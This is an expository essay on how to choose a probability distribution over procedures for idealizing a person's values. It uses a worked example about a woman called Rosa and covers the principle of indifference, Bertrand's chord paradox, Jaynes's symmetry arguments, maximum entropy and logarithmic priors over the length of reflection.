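# Choosing a probability distribution over ways of idealizing values, and the principle of indifference

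## Value idealization, random choice and the principle of indifference

Value idealization works out what a person should value by asking what that person would value under better conditions, such as with more information or after longer reflection. Philosophers have built theories of well-being, reasons for action and value itself on this idea, and some researchers have proposed it as a guide to what an advanced AI should pursue on people's behalf. An idealization procedure specifies how to get from a person's present attitudes to improved ones, and its endpoint is the set of values it produces. Many procedures look reasonable, and they may have different endpoints. One suggestion is to pick a procedure at random or to average over them, either of which requires a probability distribution over the procedures. The obvious choice is to give each procedure equal probability, but what counts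 as a single procedure depends on how one describes the options.

### Why procedures may disagree

Suppose Rosa wants to buy an old sailing boat and does not know that its hull is rotten. If she knew, she would stop wanting the boat, and most people would agree that buying it is a mistake by her own standards. Much of the appeal of idealization comes from cases like this, because it explains how people can be wrong about what to want without assuming that values exist independently of people.

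Now suppose the hull is sound, and Rosa is torn between buying the boat and paying for her niece's training as a nurse. A surveyor's report can't settle that. She could think it over alone for a month, talk it through with her family, or spend a summer sailing with friends and see how she feels in September. All three are sensible ways of finding out what she cares about. But idealizing her values now means making her mixed wishes coherent, which is harder than correcting a factual error, and the result may depend on which method she uses.

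According to idealizing subjectivism, a thing is valuable relative to a person *because* that person would value it after idealization. The subjectivist therefore cannot judge an idealization procedure by how reliably it detects the correct values, since the procedure's endpoint is what makes them correct. That test would be available if Rosa's improved self merely detected values that existed independently of the idealization.

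Philosophers drawn to the view have raised this difficulty themselves. One worry is path dependence. What Rosa reads or tries first can affect how she responds to everything that follows, so the same books and experiences in a different order could leave her with different values. Or suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and turns nearly every reader into an egoist. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her idealization should include reading it. She would call the change brainwashing now, but insight after reading the novel. In coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI, this sort of unpredictability is called "spread".

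Full information has the best claim to be a privileged condition, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world. But a fully informed Rosa still has to settle the conflicts among her own wishes and decide how much weight to give general principles against particular intuitions, and facts alone do not determine those weights. Her own preferences about reflection may not determine them either, since she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the boat. And if her present preferences always win, she can never be wrong about them. Asking which procedure her *idealized* self would choose is circular, because one needs a procedure to say who that self is. Looking for a procedure that the resulting self would endorse doesn't help much either, because successful brainwashing could pass that test.

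A related argument is that idealization gives each person too many ideal selves. Imagine a woman who wants health, friends and interesting work, but who wants above all to protect the environment. A conservationist, a climate scientist and an investor in green technology could each be a coherent and fully informed version of her. So could a saboteur of power stations, because a subjectivist cannot exclude the saboteur by appealing to moral rules that hold whatever anyone desires. A single ideal self might be able to survey all these lives and find them equally good, so that its advice is a tie. If no single mind could compare them all, she has several ideal selves with opposed advice. A natural tie-breaker is to prefer the ideal self that keeps most of her present values, but it is unclear whether to count those values by number, by strength or in some other way. This tie-breaker also relies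 on her present self, whose defects were the reason for idealizing.

A defender of idealization can reasonably hope that ideal selves will converge on some questions, since no plausible version of Rosa ends up wanting to burn the money. Where the ideal selves disagree, they could vote, or the actual person could choose which of them to trust. Averaging and drawing lots are also options, and they appeal because they seem impartial. But somebody has to decide which selves to include and how to weight them, which raises the same circularity about choosing a procedure. It doesn't follow that every weighting is equally good, just as a family that cannot agree on how to choose a holiday can still reject a method that sends them somewhere they all hate.

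### The problem in symbols

Let R be the set of procedures under consideration and E the set of endpoints. A function f takes each procedure r to its endpoint f(r), and a distribution P gives the procedures their probabilities. The chance of an endpoint e is the total probability of the procedures that lead to it:

Q(e) = P({r in R : f(r) = e}).

For Rosa, let r₁ be the month alone, r₂ the talks with her family and r₃ the summer at sea. Suppose r₁ and r₂ both end in F, a set of values that puts family first, and r₃ ends in A, which puts adventure first. Three choices of P give three different lotteries over the same two endpoints.

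| Probabilities of r₁, r₂, r₃ | Chance of F | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/10, 1/10, 8/10 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Someone would get the second row by dividing the options into "reflecting at home" and "reflecting at sea", giving each a probability of one half, and then splitting the home half evenly. Averaging uses the same P. If F rates paying for the niece's training at 10 and A rates it at 2, and we generously assume that the two scales are comparable, the average rating is about 7.3 under the first row, 6 under the second and 3.6 under the third.

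The instruction to "choose at random" excludes only endpoints that no procedure reaches. If there are finitely many procedures, P can be chosen to produce any distribution Q over the endpoints that at least one of them reaches. One such P gives probability Q(e), for each endpoint e, to a single procedure that leads to e, and zero to all other procedures. Another shares Q(e) equally among all the procedures that lead to e, which avoids those zeros. For instance, F has a 99 percent chance if P is 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. If every procedure leads to the same endpoint, however, that endpoint has chance 1 whatever P is.

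People who disagree only slightly about P will also disagree only slightly about the chance of each endpoint. If two distributions, P and P′, differ by at most d on every set of procedures, then no endpoint's chance differs by more than d. This is because the chance of an endpoint e is the probability of the set of procedures that lead to e, which by assumption differs by at most d between P and P′. In the table, the first two rows differ by at most 1/6 on any set, and the chance of F differs by exactly 1/6.

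The condition has to cover sets of procedures, because two distributions can be close on every single procedure and still differ greatly on the chance of an outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 procedures, of which 500 lead to F and 500 to A. Equal weights give each procedure a probability of 0.001. A second distribution gives 0.002 to each procedure that leads to F and nothing to the others. The two distributions differ by only 0.001 on each procedure, but the chance of F is one half under the first and 1 under the second. Large differences can also be harmless. For example, shifting all of r₁'s weight to r₂ doesn't change Rosa's chances.

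### The principle of indifference

The traditional way to choose P when nothing seems to favour one option over another is to give every option the same probability. Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, reduced the theory of chance to counting "equally possible" cases, those about which "we may be equally undecided". The probability of an event is the number of cases that favour it divided by the total number of cases. According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule, Jacob Bernoulli had already reasoned this way in 1713 about balls in an urn, and Johannes von Kries named the rule the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, found that name clumsy and renamed it the principle of indifference. In his formulation, if there is no known reason to assert one of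 several alternatives rather than another, then relative to that knowledge they have equal probability.

Applying the principle of indifference requires a partition, a set of mutually exclusive options that together cover every possibility. Keynes showed that the resulting probabilities depend on which partition is used. Suppose someone knows nothing about the areas or populations of countries. By the principle, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is therefore twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if the same person compares the British Isles with France directly, the principle makes the two equally likely. Rosa's first two rows differ for the same reason.

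Keynes kept the principle but added two conditions. First, the relevant evidence must be symmetrical, so that whatever bears on one alternative has a counterpart bearing on the other. Second, no alternative may split further into alternatives of the same form. "Lives in country x" meets the second condition if one defines "country" so that no country contains two others.

Idealization procedures have trouble meeting either condition. "A month of thinking alone" splits into a month alone in the mountains and a month alone in a city flat, which are both procedures themselves, and it is hard to see where the splitting should stop. If there is no natural stopping point, Keynes's own rule makes the principle inapplicable. Symmetrical evidence is just as hard to establish. Keynes pointed out that we must judge a known difference irrelevant before we can say it gives no reason for a preference.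 Thinking alone differs from thinking in company, and anyone who judges that difference irrelevant has already taken a view on what good reflection involves.

Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many procedures, so a measure has to replace it. A measure assigns sizes to sets of options, and a probability distribution is a measure whose total is 1. A uniform distribution gives equal probability to sets of equal size. The natural size of a set on a finite list is the number of its members, but on a continuum someone has to decide which sets are the same size. The textbook example of how this can go wrong is the random chord of a circle, for which Joseph Bertrand found three different probabilities for the same event.

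### Setting beliefs and setting chances

One can use the principle of indifference to set degrees of belief or to set the chances of a lottery one is designing, and it is easy to confuse these uses. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann 2022) distinguishes the two kinds of probability involved: epistemic probability, which is relative to a given body of evidence, and objective chance, which is relative to the widest evidence that is or could be available. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before looking, the epistemic probability of heads is still one half, but the objective chance is now 0 or 1, because anyone could lift the cup.

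Suppose Rosa thinks that exactly one of her three procedures has authority over her, but she doesn't know which. Then P can be her degrees of belief, and her ignorance is at least the right kind of basis for them. A subjectivist who thinks that no procedure has special authority can't use P this way, because there is no hidden fact for her to be unsure about. For her, P is a set of chances to build into a device, and Laplace's "equally undecided" doesn't help her set them. Even if she knows exactly where each procedure leads, she still has to decide how likely the device should be to pick it.

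Philosophers of lotteries disagree about how much the two uses differ. In *Lotteries and Probability Theory*, Stone (2010) compared frequentist, objective, subjective and logical conceptions of probability. He argued that only the logical conception, Keynes's view that probability is a relation between evidence and a conclusion, makes sense of what lotteries contribute to decisions. John Broome, whose work Spiekermann draws on, thinks a fair lottery needs more than this. Believing that one gives people an equal chance is different from giving them one, and a candidate has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards". If Broome is right, balanced ignorance could justify Rosa's beliefs without being enough to make a lottery fair.

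### Four senses of "neutral"

Equal probabilities are attractive because they seem to favour no option. But "favouring" can mean four different things, so a distribution that is neutral in one sense may not be in another.

A distribution is *evidentially* neutral if it gives equal probability to options that the evidence supports equally. Keynes had this sense of neutrality in mind, and it applies to beliefs.

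A lottery is *fair* if each claimant's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of their claim. Spiekermann takes this standard from Broome and applies it to people competing for an indivisible good, such as a single kidney. It is much less clear who the claimants are in Rosa's case. If the procedures have equal claims, each should get a one-third chance, which gives F a two-thirds chance. If the endpoints have equal claims, F should get a one-half chance. One might also say that Rosa is the only person with a claim, in which case there are no competing claimants to divide the chances between.

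A *symmetric* distribution stays the same under a stated set of changes, such as exchanges of labels. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, holds that the principle of indifference has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, and uses permutations to formulate it within a formal system of inductive logic. The result depends on which permutations are allowed. If P must stay the same under every exchange among r₁, r₂ and r₃, the three probabilities must be equal. If P need only stay the same under exchanges that preserve the endpoint, only r₁ and r₂ can be exchanged. P can then be any distribution of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a), so the probability of F, which is 2a, can be anything from 0 to 1.

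Finally, a distribution is *free of the designer's influence* if the designer could not have used it to steer the result. Stone calls this the "sanitizing" effect. In *The Luck of the Draw*, he argues that a lottery is useful because it keeps bad reasons out of a decision. It also keeps out good reasons, so it suits only decisions where the bad reasons would do more harm than the good ones would do good. This does not require equal objective chances. Spiekermann notes that even a coin everyone knows is biased will do, provided nobody knows before the toss which side it favors.

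The protection weakens once the person in charge can choose whether to hold the lottery. In one of Spiekermann's cases, an allocator can give a good directly to Y or hold a lottery between Y and Z, but cannot give it directly to Z. She ought to hold the lottery, but she might do so only because she is partial to Z. A designer who knows where every procedure leads and also picks P has far more control, because she can give the reachable endpoints any chances she likes. If she also draws up the list of procedures, she may not even need unequal weights. Listing two procedures that lead to F and one that leads to A made F twice as likely as A, even though each procedure had a probability of one third.

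## A random chord of a circle: Bertrand's three answers

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a randomly chosen chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is to be shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. He reached three different answers, each by an apparently reasonable use of indifference. He concluded that the question was ill-posed, because "choose at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. Later writers usually ask about longer chords, which replaces each answer p with 1 − p.

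The chord is easier to study than Rosa's procedures because everyone agrees about the geometry. Whatever disagreement remains must be about the distribution.

### Three ways to draw the chord

If the circle has radius 1, the side of the triangle is √3. We call a chord long if it is longer than this side. A chord whose midpoint is at distance r from the centre has length 2√(1 − r²), so it is long exactly when r is less than 1/2.

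Suppose someone picks both endpoints at random on the circumference. Rotating the circle doesn't change the chord's length, so we can fix the first endpoint and put a corner of the triangle there. The three corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is long if its second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

One could also draw a radius in any direction, pick a point on it at random, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. The chord is long if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

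One could also pick a point at random inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is long if the point falls within a concentric circle of radius 1/2. That circle has area π/4 and the whole circle has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

| What is uniform | Chance that the midpoint is within t of the centre | Chance of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the endpoints | (2/π) arcsin t | 1/3 |
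| Distance of the midpoint from the centre | t | 1/2 |
| Position of the midpoint in the disc | t² | 1/4 |

The middle column describes the three draws in the same terms. The chance that a chord passes within 0.1 of the centre is about 6.4 percent with random endpoints, 10 percent with a random distance and 1 percent with a random midpoint. Each distribution is uniform over only one of the three descriptions of the chords. If the distance is uniform, for instance, half of the midpoints fall in the central quarter of the disc's area.

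Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, explains why none of these descriptions is privileged. The set of chords has no measure of its own to which one could apply indifference, so someone has to match chords with points on a line or in the plane and use the length or area of the resulting set of points. There are infinitely many ways to do the matching. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, show how to get any answer x between 0 and 1 by matching the long chords with the numbers from 0 to x and the other chords with the numbers from x to 1, then using a uniform distribution.

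Shackel tried to eliminate the third answer. Every diameter has the same midpoint, the centre, so a uniform distribution over midpoints gives the whole set of diameters probability zero, which he considered unacceptable for such a large set. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, avoids this objection by asking only about chords that are not diameters, which leaves all three answers unchanged. Shackel's objection would also rule out the other two answers, because they give diameters probability zero too. With random endpoints, the second has probability zero of landing exactly opposite the first, and a uniformly distributed distance from the centre has probability zero of being exactly 0.

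The puzzle also arises with finitely many chords, although Bertrand thought it depended on infinity. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) recreates it with finite sets of actual chords and a uniform choice from each set. As an illustration, twelve equally spaced points on the circle are joined by 66 chords, of which 18, or about 27 percent, are long. If we instead list, for each of twelve directions, the ten chords at distances 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 from the centre, half are long. *Against Self-Location* (2024) concludes more generally that a finite list of outcomes may not be the right list for applying the principle of indifference.

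### One question or several

Shackel thinks there are only two ways to rescue the principle. The Distinction strategy is to argue that Bertrand conflated several questions, each with a single answer. The Well-posing strategy is to argue that he asked one question and that the principle, properly applied, gives it one answer. If both fail, the question is definite but the principle cannot determine its answer.

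Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, adopted the first strategy. He distinguished seven versions of the question by how the chord is generated, for instance by a procedure on the circumference, outside the circle or inside it, and allowed that there might be infinitely many. He argued that each version has a consistent answer once we know which geometric quantity is uniform, and that the paradox then disappears.

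Shackel replies that Bertrand asked a single question, even though there are several methods of choosing a chord. "How do I get to the bank?" is ambiguous if the speaker might mean a riverbank or a financial institution. Once we know she means the river, she is asking one question, even if several routes lead there. Shackel sees the methods of choosing a chord as routes of this kind, and he thinks Bertrand was asking about random choice in general. He also takes up the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's complaint that the principle of indifference was meant to supply a distribution when the problem doesn't specify one, so if someone must first tell us which quantity is uniform, we no longer need the principle. Shackel adds that if we don't know the method, we could apply the principle to that ignorance too, though he concedes that the argument is finely balanced by this stage.

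Marinoff's answer works better for designing lotteries than for forming beliefs. Anyone building a machine that draws chords has to choose a mechanism, and can say which one it is. Rosa can do the same for a device that picks among her procedures. This gives her a well-defined lottery, but stating the mechanism doesn't make it neutral.

### Jaynes's straws

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had one answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he started from the consistency rule that we must assign the same probabilities in two problems where we have the same knowledge. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies, so if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. To illustrate this, Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor.

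Rotational symmetry requires the density of chord midpoints to depend only on their distance from the centre. All three of Bertrand's distributions meet this requirement.

Rescaling is more restrictive. Let G(t) be the probability that the midpoint lies within t of the centre of a circle of radius 1, and draw a smaller circle of radius a around the same centre. A straw that crosses both circles has the same midpoint in each, and it crosses the smaller one exactly when that midpoint is within a of the centre. Among the straws that cross the smaller circle, the share with midpoints within ab of the centre is therefore G(ab)/G(a). If the small circle poses the same problem as the large one, this share must equal G(b), so

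G(ab) = G(a)G(b).

The distributions with a density that satisfy this are the powers G(t) = t^q, for any positive q. Random endpoints fail because (2/π) arcsin t is not a power of t. If the endpoints are uniform on one circle, they are not uniform on a smaller circle inside it. A random distance passes with q = 1 and a random midpoint with q = 2. Since the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, every answer strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible.

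Jaynes's translation condition compares the circle with a second one of the same size, whose centre is a small distance b from the first centre. If a straw crosses both circles and its midpoint in the first is at distance r and direction θ from the centre, its midpoint in the second is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the second centre. Jaynes required any given set of straws to have the same probability whichever circle one uses to describe it. In terms of r and θ, the density is proportional to r^(q−1) for the first circle and to |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for the second. These agree for every set of straws only if q = 1, which makes the distance uniform and the answer 1/2.

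Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction very closely. Jaynes argued that any other distribution of straws would give different results on neighbouring circles, and that a person who struggles to hit the circle at all can hardly control such differences. He concluded that we should be indifferent between problems that differ only in what the question leaves open, rather than between events, which he thought relies too much on intuition.

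Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. The translation argument treats chords in different circles as parts of the same infinite line, so selecting a chord in one circle also selects one in every other circle the line crosses. This is true of tossed straws, but a question about a chord of a circle doesn't require it.

Drory's objection is more damaging, because he keeps all three symmetries and still recovers all three of Bertrand's answers. In one version, each straw turns freely on a dart. The thrower hits a point inside the circle, then turns the straw until that point is the midpoint of the chord. When the circle moves, the dart stays in place and the chord changes, whereas with Jaynes's loose straws the line stays in place and the midpoint changes. If r and r′ are the distances from the dart to the old and new centres, translation invariance now requires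 r^(q−2) = (r′)^(q−2), so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

For random endpoints, Drory imagines a person standing at the centre of the circle who spins a needle, walks to the circumference in the direction it points, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. If the needle points out of the circle, the person extends the line backwards. Two angles fully describe the draw, so the circle's size and position don't affect it. Because the person may face any way before each spin, both angles must be uniformly distributed, which gives the answer 1/3.

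So Jaynes's symmetries select an answer only in combination with a mechanism, which determines what it means for the draw to stay the same when the circle moves. Jaynes can still reply that a person tossing straws, unlike the dart thrower and the spinner, does not need to know where the circle is. That is a good reason to expect 1/2 when the lines are there before anyone draws a circle, but a much weaker one when someone is deliberately making a chord.

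### Relabelling and maximum entropy

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, trace the paradox to what they call labelling invariance. They formulate the principle of indifference using the Haar measure, the measure that stays the same under the symmetries of a space, such as arc length under rotations of a circle. Labelling invariance is, roughly, the condition that relabelling the outcomes of one such space as the outcomes of another always preserves their probabilities. It fails, for example, when we label the points of a circle by numbers from 0 up to 1 and then replace each number with its square. The half-circle from 0 to 1/2 becomes the quarter-circle from 0 to 1/4, and its uniform probability drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

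Gyenis and Rédei read Bertrand's paradox as a proof that labelling invariance fails, but deny that this undermines the principle. Relabelling doesn't change how likely an event is. In the example, anyone who squares the labels can carry the old probabilities over to the new ones, and the event keeps its probability of 1/2. Its probability changes when they instead discard the old distribution and declare the new labels uniform. But Gyenis and Rédei accept that the principle cannot guarantee accurate predictions, so it doesn't tell us which labels to start with. Shackel and Rowbottom doubt that this general result about Haar measures captures Bertrand's problem, since chords come with no such measure.

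Another proposal replaces indifference with the maximum entropy principle, which Jaynes had championed in other work. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution leaves us. For a finite list with probabilities pᵢ, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Under the principle, we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. With natural logarithms, Rosa's three distributions from the earlier table have entropies of about 1.10, 1.04 and 0.64. The equal distribution has the highest, so on a finite list with no further information the principle gives the same answer as indifference.

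On a continuum, entropy depends on the description too. If we describe chords by the distance r, which ranges from 0 to 1, the highest-entropy distribution is uniform in r, and the probability of a long chord is 1/2. If we describe the same chords by r² instead, the highest-entropy distribution is uniform in r², and the probability is 1/4.

Shackel and Rowbottom show that considering all descriptions at once doesn't resolve the paradox. Their main argument is that entropy on a continuum can be unbounded, so infinitely many distributions over chords tie for the maximum. If these distributions disagree about the probability of a long chord, the paradox returns. If they agree, the probability must be 1/2, because every distribution that favours long chords has a mirror image that favours the rest by the same amount. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to chords shorter than half the triangle's side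 and 1/2 to chords of intermediate length, so the three probabilities add up to 1½ when they should add up to 1. Excluding the distributions with unbounded entropy would need a justification, and even then, they argue, two of Bertrand's original distributions would tie.

In 2007 Shackel considered the paradox unresolved and thought it refuted the general principle of indifference. Shackel (2024), in a book also called *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, offers a solution that he describes as in the spirit of Bertrand's. He argues that a more general principle about knowledge limits when indifference applies. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends an alternative based on averaging over distributions, but grants that the underlying geometry must be supplied separately. A restriction like Shackel's is easier to accept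 for beliefs than for lotteries, because a person can decline to assign a probability, but Rosa's device has to give each procedure some chance of being selected.

### Symmetries for idealization procedures

Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position. Jaynes could turn these omissions into equations because it is clear what happens to a chord when its circle is rotated, enlarged or moved. Idealization procedures have no obvious counterpart to these changes. The two most plausible candidates are renaming the procedures and changing the person whose values are being idealized.

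It shouldn't matter that we call the month alone r₁ and the summer at sea r₃. On a weak reading, this means that a procedure keeps its probability when its name changes. Every distribution meets this requirement, since a summer at sea with probability 8/10 still has 8/10 under a new name. On a strong reading, the probabilities must stay the same when we swap the procedures themselves, which makes all three equal. But we should accept the strong reading only if we already think the differences between the procedures are irrelevant, and Keynes said we must make that judgement *before* applying indifference.

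Jaynes applied the strong reading to poker. A question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the answer must be the same under all 52! rearrangements of the cards. If the chances of a hand depended on the initial order, we would say the dealer hadn't shuffled properly. The symmetry is justified because a good shuffle moves the cards without regard to what is printed on them. Rosa has no comparable process for her procedures unless she builds a device to treat them alike, and she can't justify the symmetry by appealing to a device she built to produce it.

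Even the strong reading takes the list of procedures as given, so dividing the summer at sea into two procedures would still change Rosa's chances. If there are infinitely many procedures, the strong reading is impossible to satisfy. Suppose Rosa numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. They would all need the same probability, but the total would then be zero or infinite, when it has to be 1. On a continuum, allowing every one-to-one exchange leads to the same contradiction as giving each of the three kinds of chord probability 1/2. Jaynes suspected that some problems are "overdetermined" in this way, with so much left unspecified that no distribution can respect all the symmetries. His solution works because he allowed only rotations, rescalings and shifts. To copy it, Rosa would need a reason to allow some exchanges of procedures and forbid others.

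Keeping the probabilities the same when the person changes is more promising as a requirement of fairness. Suppose Rosa's friend Tom has the same three procedures available. If it shouldn't matter whose values are being idealized, each procedure must have the same probability for Tom as for Rosa. A designer who thinks Tom needs more adventure could not then raise the probability of the summer at sea for him alone. But she could still give the procedures probabilities of 1/10, 1/10 and 8/10 for everybody, because this symmetry doesn't determine how to divide the probability among one person's procedures. Rotational symmetry is similar in Bertrand's problem, where Jaynes called it irrelevant to the distribution of chord lengths.

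An argument closer to Jaynes's translation argument would need a way of matching Rosa's procedures with Tom's, as the straw that crosses two circles matches a chord of one with a chord of the other. Suppose we add a summer in the mountains to both lists. Rosa loves sailing and is afraid of heights, while Tom loves climbing and gets seasick. If we match procedures by activity, her summer at sea corresponds to his summer at sea. If we match them by what they mean to the person, her summer at sea corresponds to his summer in the mountains, and her summer in the mountains to his at sea.

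Either matching alone leaves Rosa's own probabilities open. Requiring both makes the two summers equally likely for each person, so the probabilities have the form (a, b, c, c), with the month alone and the family talks still unconstrained. More matchings would add more equalities, but we would have to justify each one. Like the choice between loose straws and darts, the choice of matching determines what must stay fixed when we move from one case to the next. Someone worried about designers tailoring procedures to individuals will prefer to match by activity, while someone who thinks a seasick man won't learn much about himself on a boat will match by what the summer means to him.

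## A random length of reflection: one quantity on several scales

A chord has endpoints, a midpoint and a distance from the centre, so people can reasonably disagree about which of these to randomize. The same problem arises when the options differ in only one respect, such as size. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how likely a cube is to have an edge of at most 1 cm. If edge length is uniform, the answer is 1/2. But the cubes also have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, so a uniform face area gives 1/4 and a uniform volume gives 1/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that one could equally use any higher power of the edge length.

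Many idealizing conditions also come in degrees. Suppose Rosa's device has to choose how long her idealized self reflects, from 1 to 1,000 years. She ends with the family-first values F if she reflects for 100 years or less, and with the adventurous values A if she reflects for longer. The probability that she ends with A is then the probability that T, the length of her reflection in years, exceeds 100.

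If T is uniform in years, that chance is the length of the stretch from 100 to 1,000 divided by the length of the whole range:

(1000 − 100)/(1000 − 1) ≈ 0.90.

If the logarithm of T is uniform, each tenfold range of T has the same probability. The base-10 logarithm runs from 0 to 3 and equals 2 at 100 years, so the probability that T exceeds 100 years is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) ≈ 0.33.

We could also describe the length by the rate 1/T. If reflecting means working through a fixed programme of books and conversations, this is the share of the programme that Rosa completes each year. It runs from 0.001 to 1, and T exceeds 100 when the rate is below 0.01. A uniform rate therefore gives

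(0.01 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.009.

| What is uniform | Density at t years | Median length | Chance of passing 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1/999 | about 500 years | 0.90 |
| Logarithm of years | 1/(t ln 1000) | about 32 years | 0.33 |
| Rate, 1/years | 1/(0.999 t²) | about 2 years | 0.009 |

A designer who wants Rosa to end up adventurous can make that a hundred times more likely by spreading probability evenly over years instead of over the rate, and can truthfully call either distribution uniform.

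The densities in the table come from the change-of-variable formula. Suppose x has density p(x), and y is another description of the same quantity that always rises or always falls as x rises. The density of y is then

q(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|,

where x is the value that corresponds to y. The factor |dx/dy| is the amount of x packed into a small stretch of y. For the rate u = 1/t, |du/dt| is 1/t², so a constant density in u becomes a density in t that falls with the square of the length. A uniform distribution stays uniform only if |dx/dy| is constant, as it is when we convert years to months.

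Converting a distribution in this way leaves the probability of every event unchanged, as with Gyenis and Rédei's relabelled circle. The answers conflict only if Rosa instead assigns a uniform distribution to the new quantity.

### Removing the upper limit

The limit of 1,000 years is arbitrary. Someone who defines Rosa's values as whatever ten copies of her would want after 1,000 years of thought could as easily have chosen a hundred copies or a billion years. For any process we name, a longer one might catch mistakes it missed.

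We can't avoid the question by making every length from one year upwards equally likely. No probability distribution does this, for the same reason that none gives equal probability to every procedure in an endless numbered list: the total would be zero or infinite instead of 1. Ruling out the zero case assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule is controversial. Without it, every one-year interval can have probability zero while the whole range has probability 1. But then, whatever number of years we name, Rosa is certain to reflect for longer.

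Statisticians do use densities with an infinite total, which they call improper. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* (D'Agostini, 2003) treats them as limits of ordinary distributions that extend several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds that one must check that the distribution updated on the data has a finite total. This can work for estimating an unknown quantity, because the data may rule out the extremes. Rosa's device receives no data before it chooses, so it needs a proper distribution from the start.

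Taking a limit doesn't give her one either. If we raise the cap from 1,000 to a million years, her chance of passing 100 years goes from 0.90 to 0.9999 with uniform years, and from 0.33 to 0.67 with uniform logarithms. Both approach 1 as the cap rises further. The rate, however, stays between 0 and 1 no matter how long she may reflect, so it can have a uniform distribution even with no cap. That distribution gives her a chance of 0.01 of passing 100 years, although her *average* length of reflection is then infinite. But 1/√T and 1/T² also stay between 0 and 1, so this isn't a reason to prefer the rate to them. Making them uniform gives chances of 0.1 and 0.0001.

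If Rosa's values eventually stop changing, the first two limits are at least sensible, since they put all the probability on the values she settles into. If her values keep changing, there may be no limit. Suppose she has F from 1 to 10 years, A from 10 to 100, F again from 100 to 1,000, and so on. With uniform years, her chance of F is 0.91 if the cap is 1,000 years, 0.09 if it is 10,000, 0.91 again if it is 100,000, and so on without settling. With uniform logarithms, it settles towards one half, but only because the changes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale. If they came at 10 years, 10¹⁰ years, 10¹⁰⁰ years and so on, the chance would keep swinging with uniform logarithms too.

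So even with a random length, someone has to decide roughly where to stop. Under any proper distribution over finite lengths, there is some length that Rosa has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding, and whoever chooses the distribution roughly chooses that length.

### The case for the logarithm

*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) explains the statistician's rule, which was to make a quantity uniform if it can be any real number, and to make its logarithm uniform if it can only be positive. The usual argument for using the logarithm is scale invariance. If multiplying everything by a constant leaves the problem unchanged, then an interval should keep its weight when we multiply both its ends by the same number. The intervals from 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 must then have equal weight. Only a density proportional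 to 1/t has this invariance, and it is uniform in the logarithm of t.

This rule solves a version of the cube problem. Van Fraassen considers cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, and asks how likely an edge is to be under 2 cm. The rule gives log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. If the question is instead whether the face area is under 4 cm², given that it lies between 1 and 9, both logarithms double and the probability stays the same. The rule also gives the same probabilities for years and for the rate, because log(1/t) is −log t, so Rosa's chance of passing 100 years is one third on either description.

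Scale invariance assumes more than that the choice of unit doesn't matter. A uniform distribution already meets that weaker condition. A length that is uniform between 1 and 1,000 years is also uniform between 12 and 12,000 months, and the chance of passing 100 years, or 1,200 months, is 0.90 either way. Applied to reflection, scale invariance treats going from one year to ten as just as big a step as going from 100 to 1,000. This is plausible if reflection has steeply diminishing returns, but less plausible if something changes at particular lengths, such as the few decades it takes to raise children or the point at which Rosa can no longer remember why she wanted the boat.

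The logarithm also makes the *lower* limit important. With a minimum of one day instead of one year, Rosa's chance of passing 100 years falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and with a minimum of one second it is below 0.10. If the distribution is uniform in years, her chance is 0.90 whichever minimum is used. *Optimal prior for Bayesian inference in a constrained parameter space* (2017) makes a similar complaint about statistical uses of the logarithm, which can put very large weight on values too small for the data to distinguish from zero.

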